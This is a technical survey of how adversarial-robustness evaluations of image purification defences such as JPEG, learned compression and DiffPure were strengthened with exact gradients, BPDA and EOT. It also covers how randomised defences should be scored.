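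Athalye and colleagues chose a method for each transformation based on what blocked its gradient. They used EOT for the random crops and BPDA with the identity for bit-depth reduction and JPEG. Variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so for these they combined EOT and BPDA. At the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, the attack reduced the strongest defence to 0% accuracy and produced the chosen wrong label every time. They mention, from correspondence with Guo and colleagues, that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

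The same tools defeated Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. Using BPDA with perturbations of up to 4/255, Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to zero. They also made the classifier output their chosen label for 97% of images. They counted an attack as successful only if the randomised defence produced that label in at least nine out of ten runs.

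PixelDefend purifies an input by using a generative model to search nearby for the most probable image, one pixel at a time. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. It described an end-to-end attack as impractical because the gradients vanish and the attack takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the purifier, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

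Athalye and colleagues only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that its generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would pass unchanged to the classifier. In practice, the search for the closest image makes errors that disrupt the attack, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

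### A loss that matches the decision

An accurate gradient doesn't help an attack that optimises the wrong loss. For a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, the usual classification loss normally works. Räber and colleagues also tried maximising the squared difference between an image and its compressed version, hoping that severe distortion would make the classifier fail. With JPEG at 4/255, this left 68.7% accuracy, compared with 70.3% without an attack. The size of the reconstruction error doesn't determine whether the classifier is right.

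Defences with more complicated decision rules need a more carefully chosen attack loss. Tramèr and colleagues say the loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence they studied has a classifier and a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. The developers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But that detector might not belong to the predicted class, in which case the attack was raising a score the defence doesn't check. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, pushed the classifier towards it, and raised only that class's detector score, repeating this for each wrong class. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

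An attack can succeed even if its objective isn't fully consistent with the defence's decision rule. Another defence takes a majority vote of three classifiers, so an attack only needs to fool two of them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of all three, knowing that this didn't match the vote, and still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

### What went wrong in thirteen evaluations

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated included detectors, ensembles and new training losses as well as input processing. The common faults in the original evaluations were attacks with too few steps, unsuitable loss functions, gradients that didn't account for randomness, and attacks that left out part of the defence. Since no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

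Of the thirteen defences, ME-Net is the most useful example for someone evaluating a denoiser. It deletes random pixels and fills in the gaps by approximating the image as a low-rank matrix. Its developers tested it thoroughly, including with BPDA, which left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They restarted the attack several times to account for the randomness, but computed the gradient at each step from a single random mask. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks at every step reduced accuracy to 15%.

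Tramèr and colleagues then removed the denoiser and attacked the classifier alone, but couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and repaired images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, so most of the remaining 15% probably came from the classifier rather than the cleaning step. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives over 40% with the same type of network.

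A similar mistake affected the testing of a defence that blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its developers had run several attacks separately and averaged the resulting perturbations, but averaging weak perturbations doesn't produce a strong one. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same classifier's 42.5% without blending.

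Tramèr and colleagues did not reduce every defence's robust accuracy to zero, and they don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. Their best attack left one detector-based classifier with 37% robust accuracy, compared with 55% in the original evaluation. They believed 37% was close to the true value because the defence was simple and extra steps and restarts improved the attack by only about one percentage point.

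### When the identity is a poor stand-in

BPDA with the identity assumes that the denoiser roughly returns its input. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption makes it suitable for filters and JPEG but not for diffusion purifiers. When they mapped how different purifiers respond to a clean image, mean filtering, Gaussian filtering and JPEG largely preserved its structure, while diffusion purifiers made substantial, structured changes.

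They also built attacks at 4/255 through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried them on other purifiers. With the identity on the backward pass, the attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against JPEG but only 15.8% against DiffPure, which gets about 5% of these images wrong without an attack. With real gradients through the small purifier, they succeeded 82.2% of the time against JPEG and 63.6% against DiffPure. These are all transferred attacks, so they don't directly measure how well BPDA works when the attacker can run the target purifier, but they do show that replacing the purifier's gradient with the identity loses a lot of information about diffusion purifiers.

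A stand-in works when the denoiser's output changes with its input in roughly the way the stand-in predicts. Similarity between the output and the input is only a rough guide to this. On average, a quantiser passes changes on at full size, as the identity predicts. A diffusion purifier erases changes in some directions and keeps them in others, and an attacker using the identity can't tell which directions are which. The match doesn't have to be close, though. Tramèr and colleagues found that the version of ME-Net they attacked barely fills in the pixels it drops, so its output is roughly the original image with random pixels missing. Yet applying the identity to the whole preprocessing step worked slightly better than applying it only to the filling-in.

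If the identity function approximates the denoiser poorly, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate the denoiser and use that network's gradients. Räber and colleagues did this for several learned compressors, which are neural networks that encode an image compactly and then rebuild it. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier on each compressor's output under attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. For JPEG, "real gradients" means the gradients of the smoothed version.

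| Compressor | No attack | Oblivious attack | Real gradients | Identity stand-in | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

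(The trained stand-in had 100 attack steps and the others ten, which favours it.)

Hyperprior clearly masks its gradients, even though it is fully differentiable. A white-box attack with its real gradients does not reduce accuracy, and Räber and colleagues got almost the same result when they replaced those gradients with random noise. When the attack uses gradients from a trained stand-in, accuracy falls to 1%. An evaluator who ran only the white-box attack would have reported a nearly perfect defence.

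The identity column also supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. Hyperprior lowers the classifier's clean accuracy by only about two points, so it presumably changes images very little, and attacks that substitute the identity for its gradients work well. HiFiC and CRDR redraw more of the image, and attacks on them work much better with the real gradients.

### Compression that resisted attack

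CRDR, which has an adjustable realism setting, did best in these tests when that setting was high. Realism here means how closely the rebuilt images, as a group, resemble natural photographs. A compressor trained for realism replaces discarded detail with plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, while one trained only for accuracy tends to leave visible artefacts.

Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes the defence hard to attack for two reasons. It avoids artefacts that would confuse the classifier, and the invented detail covers up what remains of the perturbation. They say that gradient masking isn't the cause. The effect of more attack steps, measured on 5,000 images at 4/255, is a good place to start in judging this:

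| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Nearly half of the apparent robustness at ten steps disappears by 400, so that part only meant that the attack needed more computation. But the curve is almost flat after 200 steps, so running the same attack for longer probably wouldn't remove much of the remaining 19%.

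High realism also does better under the longer attack, with 19.2% accuracy against 7.7% for low realism. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the low-realism setting damages clean images much more. High realism retains 31% of its clean accuracy and low realism 17%, a smaller relative gap but still a substantial one.

The evidence against gradient masking is weaker. Räber and colleagues measured how rough the loss is around an attacked image and found it about equally rough for both realism settings, which suggests that realism doesn't add masking. But in both settings the loss was about six times as rough as for the bare classifier, so both may mask gradients somewhat. At 16/255, the trained stand-in reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 8.0%, while ten steps with real gradients reduced it to 13.9%. Gradients from a different realism setting also worked slightly better than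 the real ones.

Their tests of repeated compression show how misleading masking can be. Fifty rounds of JPEG kept 67.9% accuracy at 8/255 when the attack differentiated through all fifty. When it differentiated through just one, accuracy fell to 7.1%, about the same as for a defence that compresses once. The best attack on repeated CRDR also used fewer rounds than the defence.

So some of CRDR's resistance is probably real, and 19% is an upper estimate of it. Räber and colleagues used the standard classification loss for their main attacks and didn't repeat them with different random seeds. Nobody has ruled out that a better gradient or loss would make the attacks more successful.

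Even at face value, CRDR's benefit is limited. At ten steps, its 35.9% accuracy looks slightly better than the 33.2% and 28.0% of two older adversarially trained classifiers, but by 400 steps it has lost that lead unless their accuracy falls just as steeply. Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR before eleven leading robust classifiers, and at 4/255 it lowered the accuracy of every one by 3.9 to 6.0 points. They suggest that compression may remove features these classifiers rely on.

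If realism does help, diffusion models should make the best purifiers, since they produce the most realistic images. But computing time limits the evidence on them more than on any other purifier. CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, so a 400-step attack on thousands of images is feasible. One diffusion purifier took over an hour for the same 100 images. An attack that used a model trained to imitate this purifier failed, leaving 69% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 68% on clean images, probably because the model couldn't reproduce the purifier's random variation. Attacking a faster version with real gradients took two days on two data-centre GPUs and covered 64 images.

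## Diffusion purifiers and the need for exact gradients

Most diffusion purifiers are variants of DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than that of the adversarially trained classifiers they compared it with. Within two years, other researchers had lowered the estimate to about 46% without changing the defence. Most of the drop came from better ways of computing the attacker's gradient.

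### How DiffPure works

DiffPure combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and trains neither. It treats noise as a process in time, from $t = 0$ (a clean picture) to $t = 1$ (pure noise), and handles each input in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the input, up to a chosen time $t^*$.
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0, which removes the noise a little at a time.
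3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step needs only one calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ is a preset schedule for how fast noise is added. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1. With the usual schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast. Each pixel value receives noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, while the attack has changed it by at most 8.

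The reverse process takes 100 small steps of the form

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[\hat{x} + 2s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

where $dt$ is negative because time runs backwards. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. Each step moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise, $d\bar{w}$, so two runs on the same input give different outputs.

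### What the noise hides

Nie and colleagues argue that the noise obscures the attack. They prove that adding noise steadily reduces the KL divergence between clean and attacked images, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. With enough noise, the two sets would be indistinguishable, and the reverse process would treat them alike.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference at $t^* = 0.1$, and for a single image it can still be large. Suppose an attack moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps. The noise at each pixel is about five times as large, but the pixel changes add up along the direction of the attack. In that direction, the noisy attacked image is about 420 steps from the noisy clean one on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 41 steps. Anyone who knew the attacker's pattern could tell the two apart almost every time.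 The noisy image therefore still contains information about the attack that can affect the diffusion model's output.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, argue that clean and attacked images often remain noticeably different after the purifier adds noise, so a diffusion model trained only on clean images is not ideal for purification. They instead train the model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones.

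More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one, with high probability, by

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|x_a - x\| + C_1\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}-1} + \frac{C_2}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}$$

where $x_a - x$ is the change the attacker made, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A larger $t^*$ makes $\alpha$ smaller and the last two terms larger, which is a reason to keep $t^*$ small. But the bound is never below the size of the attack itself, as Li and colleagues point out, so it doesn't guarantee that purification removes anything. (A small distance to the clean image wouldn't guarantee a correct label anyway.)

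The best $t^*$ therefore has to come from experiments. Li and colleagues tested a fast version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Raising $t^*$ from 0.10 to 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that robust accuracy also starts to fall once $t^*$ exceeds about 0.2.

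### Differentiating through a hundred steps

To run PGD on DiffPure, an attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original input, through all 100 denoising steps. The usual software stores every intermediate result and then works backwards through them. Each step runs a large neural network whose results must be stored, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps on a 40 GB GPU.

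Nie and colleagues avoided this problem with the adjoint method. It treats the reverse process as a continuous equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation, which runs from the purified image back to the noisy one. This needs very little memory, because the solver reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the solver takes steps of finite size, so errors accumulate and the path it reconstructs can differ from the one the image took.

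Lee and Kim proposed computing the attack's gradients through a surrogate, a shortened version of the purifier that takes 20 steps instead of 100. This is possible because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker then tests the resulting image on the full purifier. The gradient, although exact for the surrogate, only approximates the full purifier's gradient.

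Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real purifier in exchange for extra computation:

1. Purify the image as usual. Keep the partly denoised image from each step, and discard everything the network computed internally.
2. Go to the last step, reload the image that entered it, and run that step again, this time storing the internal results.
3. Use them to turn the gradient at the step's output into the gradient at its input, then discard them.
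4. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the first.

Only one step's internal results are in memory at a time. The saved images take up little space, and the extra computation is roughly one more run of the purifier. But the repeated steps must match the originals, including the time value given to the network and any random draws that affect the gradient. *MEFA*, short for *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), also computes exact gradients, using memory that does not grow with the number of steps.

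### From 70.64% to 45.83%

Lee and Kim ran two attacks on DiffPure with surrogate gradients and repeated one with adjoint gradients. Together with the original result, these runs separate the effect of the gradient from that of the attack. All four figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, 512 test images, and gradients averaged over 20 random draws.

| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD |
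|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Better gradients lowered robust accuracy by 7 points with AutoAttack and by more than 27 with PGD. PGD had looked like the weaker attack with adjoint gradients, so an evaluator choosing between the two would have wrongly picked AutoAttack. The surrogate also has to stay close to the real purifier. Robust accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack was 46.84% with 20 surrogate steps, 50.12% with 10 and 62.93% with 4.

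They also tested a deterministic variant of DiffPure with only ten denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with adjoint gradients, 35.96% with exact gradients and 36.41% with gradients from a four-step surrogate. PGD was therefore almost as effective with the surrogate as with exact gradients, while with adjoint gradients it missed about half of the attacks that succeeded with exact ones.

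Adjoint gradients can make a harmful defence look useful. SODEF, a non-diffusion defence, adds a block to an already robust classifier. The classifier alone scored 53.69%. With SODEF, it scored 57.76% under adjoint gradients but 49.28% under exact ones.

Li and colleagues then attacked DiffPure with exact gradients from checkpointing and 200 steps of PGD, again averaging over 20 draws. This left 45.83%. It looks like an improvement of one point on Lee and Kim's 46.84%, but Li and colleagues used a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. The results for that classifier are:

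| Source | Gradients | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps | 45.83% |

So using exact gradients instead of a good surrogate strengthened the attack by about five points. Kassis and colleagues found a similar gap of 4.3 points on the same classifier when they took the majority label from ten purifications.

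An attack with exact gradients also needs enough steps and samples. Li and colleagues cite an earlier exact-gradient attack that left accuracy at 53.52%, and they attribute the weaker result to too few steps or samples. Their own attack seems to have levelled off, since doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the variation between repeated runs.

This attack calls the denoising network 400,000 times for each image (200 PGD steps, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps), or about 200 million times for 512 images. The long chain of denoising steps accounts for much of this computation but may add little protection. Li and colleagues cut the chain from 100 steps to one with DDIM, a sampler that denoises without random draws. Robust accuracy went from 41.21% to 41.41%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. With the standard random sampler, however,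 shortening the chain to five steps reduced robust accuracy to 31.25% and clean accuracy to 68.75%. A developer whose purifier works with DDIM can therefore use a shorter chain and test it more thoroughly.

### What the lower scores change

The original comparison with adversarial training no longer holds for the 8/255 budget. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best adversarially trained classifier kept 70.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a five-step DiffPure kept 42.2% under their PGD attack. But neither defence had been trained for ℓ2 attacks, and DiffPure did better there, with 60.8% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 compared with 29.0% for the adversarially trained classifier. This supports the claim that purifiers generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, even though their scores are lower than first reported.

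Nie and colleagues had also found that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier. Lee and Kim found the opposite using better gradients. One such classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with $t^* = 0.1$, and 52.97% with $t^* = 0.2$.

The case of GDMP, a 2022 variant of DiffPure, shows how a weak attack can hide a bad design choice. GDMP purifies the image several times and adds guidance, which pulls each partly denoised image towards the input so that the picture keeps its content. Lee and Kim compared two types of guidance with none:

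| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves clean accuracy by up to six points but reduces robustness by up to 31 points under the stronger attack. Evaluation with BPDA doesn't reveal this loss. The loss makes sense because guidance preserves the attacked input.

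All these attacks assume white-box access, and DiffPure does much better against attacks without it. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that use only queries and one transferred from the undefended classifier. A five-step DiffPure kept an average accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Lee and Kim's white-box attack reduced the accuracy of a similar version of DiffPure to 34.3%.

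### The attack steers the diffusion model

Kassis and colleagues use a theorem about what a gradient attack optimises to dispute the claim that an attacker can't do much to a diffusion purifier itself. Proponents of diffusion purification have argued that the purifier should rarely output an adversarial example, because the model produces natural-looking images and adversarial examples aren't natural images. On this view, low attack scores reflect real protection.

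Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong after purifying the input $x$, averaged over the random draws. Write $\hat{x}_{t^*:0}$ for the whole sequence of partly denoised images, ending in the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$. Then

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \hat{x}(0))\;\nabla_x\, p(\hat{x}_{t^*:0} \mid x)\; d\hat{x}_{t^*:0}$$

The classifier's chance of being wrong about a given purified image doesn't depend on $x$, so it appears only as a weight. Only the probability of each sequence changes with $x$, so the attacker raises $Q$ by making the purifier more likely to produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues show that the gradient of $Q$ equals the average, over random draws, of the ordinary gradients through the purifier. An attacker who runs PGD with EOT is therefore already steering the diffusion model and needs no special method.

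The attack leaves the stored weights unchanged, although Kassis and colleagues describe it as changing the model's parameters. Their notation treats the network at each step as a function of the input. The proof uses nothing specific to diffusion, so it should hold for any smooth random denoiser. It shows that an attacker can influence the purifier, but experiments are needed to measure how much within a given budget.

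The theorem gives a reason to doubt attacks that add extra components. *DiffAttack* (2023) was an early attempt to overcome vanishing gradients, memory use and randomness in diffusion purifiers. It adds a loss at every denoising step to push the image off its normal path. Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients already push the image off that path, and that the additional losses can divert the attack from its real objective.

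### Faults in exact-gradient code

Kassis and colleagues also inspected earlier attacks that used checkpointing and found that gradients described as exact often weren't. They measured the size of several errors, usually on a single CIFAR-10 image, so the numbers are illustrations rather than averages.

One fault is a mismatch in time steps. A widely used library converts the starting time to a different number format before denoising. If the checkpointing code doesn't do the same, the repeated steps use slightly different times from the originals, and the differences accumulate. With $t^* = 0.1$, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. Kassis and colleagues think several earlier attacks had this fault, because those attacks probably relied on that library.

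In guided purifiers such as GDMP, the input affects the output through both the noisy starting image and the guidance at every step, but basic checkpointing follows only the first path. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. For GDMP, omitting the guidance path gave an error more than 10,000 times the size of the value it was compared with. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. GDMP had 24.06% accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack, which Kassis and colleagues say lacked these gradients, and 19.53% under the corrected attack.

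The third fault is averaging over too few random draws. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for each sample size and found that the results grew more consistent up to about 64 draws. They used up to 128 on CIFAR-10, which they made practical by purifying the copies in parallel.

Some other errors were harmless. Small differences between runs of the same GPU operation changed the gradient by less than 0.01%. Failing to reproduce the random draws hardly matters for plain DiffPure, because the noise is additive and drops out of the derivative, but it can matter if the guidance is random.

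With these faults corrected, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 to 48.05% when each final image was purified and classified once. An earlier exact-gradient attack by Yiming Liu and colleagues had reduced it to 62.11%. The 14-point difference is too large to be explained by the sample of 256 images. The new attack used only ten steps, but it also averaged over 128 draws, so the drop reflects better sampling as well as corrected code.

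A second comparison uses more closely matched settings. Kassis and colleagues repeated the earlier team's stricter test, which counts an image as broken if any of 20 final purifications fails, with 20 attack steps and ten draws. The score fell from 56.25% to 30.86%. Both figures use the strict rule, so the rule can't explain the difference.

Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had already reached 46.84% on the same classifier, and Kassis and colleagues list 46.88% for *DiffAttack*, so the 48.05% isn't a new low for DiffPure. The correction by Kassis and colleagues shows that the 62.11% was too high and brings it into line with the other estimates. Evaluators should therefore check any paper's claim to use exact gradients. A simple test is to compare each repeated denoising step with the saved original, which should match exactly. For a guided purifier, they must also check that the gradient includes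 the guidance path.

### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion (2024) starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input, and uses the input only to guide the denoising. This is meant to produce a new image with the same content but without the attacker's perturbation. The paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10.

In this design, guidance is the only route from the input to the output. An attack that ignores guidance gradients has no useful information about how to change the image, so accuracy stays close to its clean level even if the defence is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues say the original evaluation ignored these gradients. When they included the guidance path and used 128 draws, their attack reduced the score to 2.73%.

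That figure reflects both a better attack and a stricter rule, which counts an image as correct only if all 128 purifications give the right label. When Kassis and colleagues used the majority label instead, accuracy was 25.78%, so the choice of rule accounts for the 23-point difference. Kassis and colleagues don't report a corrected score for a single purification, which would be the right comparison for the 92.67%.

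The majority result still limits how accurate a single run could have been. For the 74% of images where the majority label was wrong, at most half of the purifications can have been right. Even if every purification of the remaining images was right, a single run would have been correct at most about 63% of the time. The better attack therefore accounts for a drop of at least 30 points under the original rule, and probably much more. For WideResNet-70-16, the reported 92.26% similarly fell to 27.73% under the majority rule and 4.3% under the strict rule.

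### Purifiers proposed in 2026

Papers on new purifiers still report scores well above 46%, but they use very different attacks. *PurSAMERE* (2026) claims 69.08% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best earlier purifier had 39.16% under the same attack. The defence is deterministic and the attacker knows its random seed, which removes the need to average over draws. However, the attack is 20 steps of BPDA, which uses approximate gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA, 35 points more than under their PGD attack. A denoiser called DISCO scored 47.18% under BPDA and zero under an attack with exact gradients. The 69.08% therefore can't be ranked against DiffPure's 45.83%. *PurSAMERE* purifies by minimising an expected reconstruction error, so a stronger test would differentiate through that minimisation.

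*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of an image and fills them in from the rest. Adversarial changes make the model worse at this, so the purifier adjusts the image to reduce the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, the best version reached 93.11% accuracy on clean images and 62.13% under attack at 8/255. The attack used 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws and what the paper describes as exact gradients, the same settings that Li and colleagues used.

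There is a possible gap in this test. Each purification step has the form

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{rec}(x^{s-1})\right)\right)$$

where $L_{rec}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ the step size. The sign function is flat except at zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Wherever clipping has no effect, the exact derivative of the whole step is the identity. An attack that follows it ignores how the purifier responds to changes in the image, just as BPDA with the identity does. A smooth stand-in for the sign function might give a stronger attack, and the 62.13% is hard to interpret without one.

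Dou and colleagues also claim to outperform adversarial training, with 75.83% compared with 63.35% under AutoAttack. They acknowledge, however, that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. Their PGD result of 62.13% is slightly below the adversarially trained classifier's score. With 512 images, that is roughly a tie, although the purifier has better clean accuracy and used no extra training images.

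*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports the most careful attack on recent purifiers. The researchers tested several of them on web pages that an AI agent reads, so the scores aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10. The attack uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. The researchers also extended it to 180 steps on 20 pages to check whether it had converged. Accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points for the purifier DC-4 and a further 15 points for G@0.2, so even with exact gradients, the shorter attack had overstated G@0.2's robustness.

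## Scoring a defence that uses randomness

A diffusion purifier draws fresh noise every time it runs, so it can restore an attacked image in one run and fail on the same image in the next. The robust accuracy of such a defence depends on how many times the evaluator runs it on each image and how they combine the results.

### Why one run per image misleads

Suppose a defence fails on a certain attacked image with probability 0.1 in each run, independently of other runs. An evaluator who runs the defence once will usually record the image as safe. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times gets at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the defender runs the purifier eleven times and takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong only if at least six runs fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

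Voting helps only when most runs are right. If each run fails with probability 0.6, the vote fails about 75% of the time.

| Chance that one run fails | At least one failure in ten runs | Vote over eleven runs fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost never |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 97% | 8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

(The last column assumes that all the wrong runs agree on a label. If they don't, the correct label can win with fewer than half the votes.)

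One run per image gives a fair estimate of a defence's average accuracy, but it doesn't show how the failures are spread over the images. Suppose two defences both score 70% on attacked images. The first gets the same 70% of images right in every run, so it scores 70% however many runs the evaluator makes. The second has an independent 30% chance of failing on each image in each run. It gets only 3% of images right in all of ten runs, but a majority vote over eleven runs gets 92% right.

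Real purifiers are a mixture of the two. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found that 46.3% of the images failed in some runs but not others. They also prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk from $M$ submissions needs at least $M$ runs per image. With one run, the natural estimate of the chance of surviving ten submissions is either 0 or 1. For an image that fails 10% of the time, this estimate averages 0.9, while the true chance is 0.35.

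Repeated runs lower the worst-case score even without an attack. When Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure ten times on unaltered images, its average accuracy was 90.98%, but it got only 76.56% of the images right in all ten runs. Submitting an ordinary photo ten times would therefore produce at least one wrong label for almost a quarter of images. A worst-case score under attack should be compared with the 76.56%, because some of the failures would happen without the attack.

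### Four ways to score the same defence

Let $f_\xi$ be the whole defended system with its random draws fixed at $\xi$, and let $x'$ be an attacked image with correct label $y$.

The evaluator runs the defence once on each image and reports the share of images it classifies correctly. This estimates $\Pr_\xi[f_\xi(x') = y]$, averaged over the images. The score suits a system that purifies once and gives each attacker a single attempt.

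The worst-case score over $N$ runs counts an image as correct only if all $N$ runs classify it correctly, which happens with probability $\Pr_\xi[f_\xi(x') = y]^N$. This represents an attacker who can resubmit the same image and needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues use $N = 10$ and give a login page as an example. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam or phishing filter may keep no record of earlier attempts, so there may be no limit on $N$.

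In a **majority vote**, the system purifies several copies of the image with different random draws and returns the most common label. A score from voting applies only if the deployed system also votes, which multiplies the computation needed for each prediction by the number of copies.

**If the random draws $\xi$ are fixed and known**, the attacker designs the change for them, so the score is $\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\min_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}[f_\xi(x+\delta) = y]\right]$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, consider this realistic when the attacker knows the seed or starting state of the system's random-number generator. This happens, for example, if an operator sets the same seed before every prediction, perhaps to make results reproducible, and the seed leaks.

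The four scores can differ widely even when the attack is perfect. For example, a defence might pick one of three classifiers at random for each run. The attacker can fool any one of them, but no permitted change to the input fools two at once.

| Protocol | Score of the imaginary defence |
|---|---|
| One run | 67% |
| Worst case over ten runs | 2% |
| Majority vote over eleven runs | 88% |
| Draws fixed and known | 0% |

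Each of the four scores is correct for its own deployment, so a paper that reports a single score for a randomised defence has to state which protocol produced it.

### Resubmitting the same image

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the attacker's benefit from repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients and sees only the label from each attempt.

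One experiment tested resubmission on a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. One version drew new noise for every prediction, and the other reused the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the first version fell below that of the second, even with 100 noisy copies in each vote. So voting reduces the risk from resubmission but doesn't remove it. For example, if each run fails 30% of the time, an eleven-run vote fails 8% of the time, and an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 56% chance of beating the vote at least once.

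If a defence reuses the same noise whenever it sees the same input, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. *ADS-C* (2026) uses this approach for a different purpose, to stop people from copying a model by training on its outputs. It draws its random changes from a fixed seed for each input, so repeated queries return the same answer. The drawback is that the system always makes the same mistakes on the same inputs.

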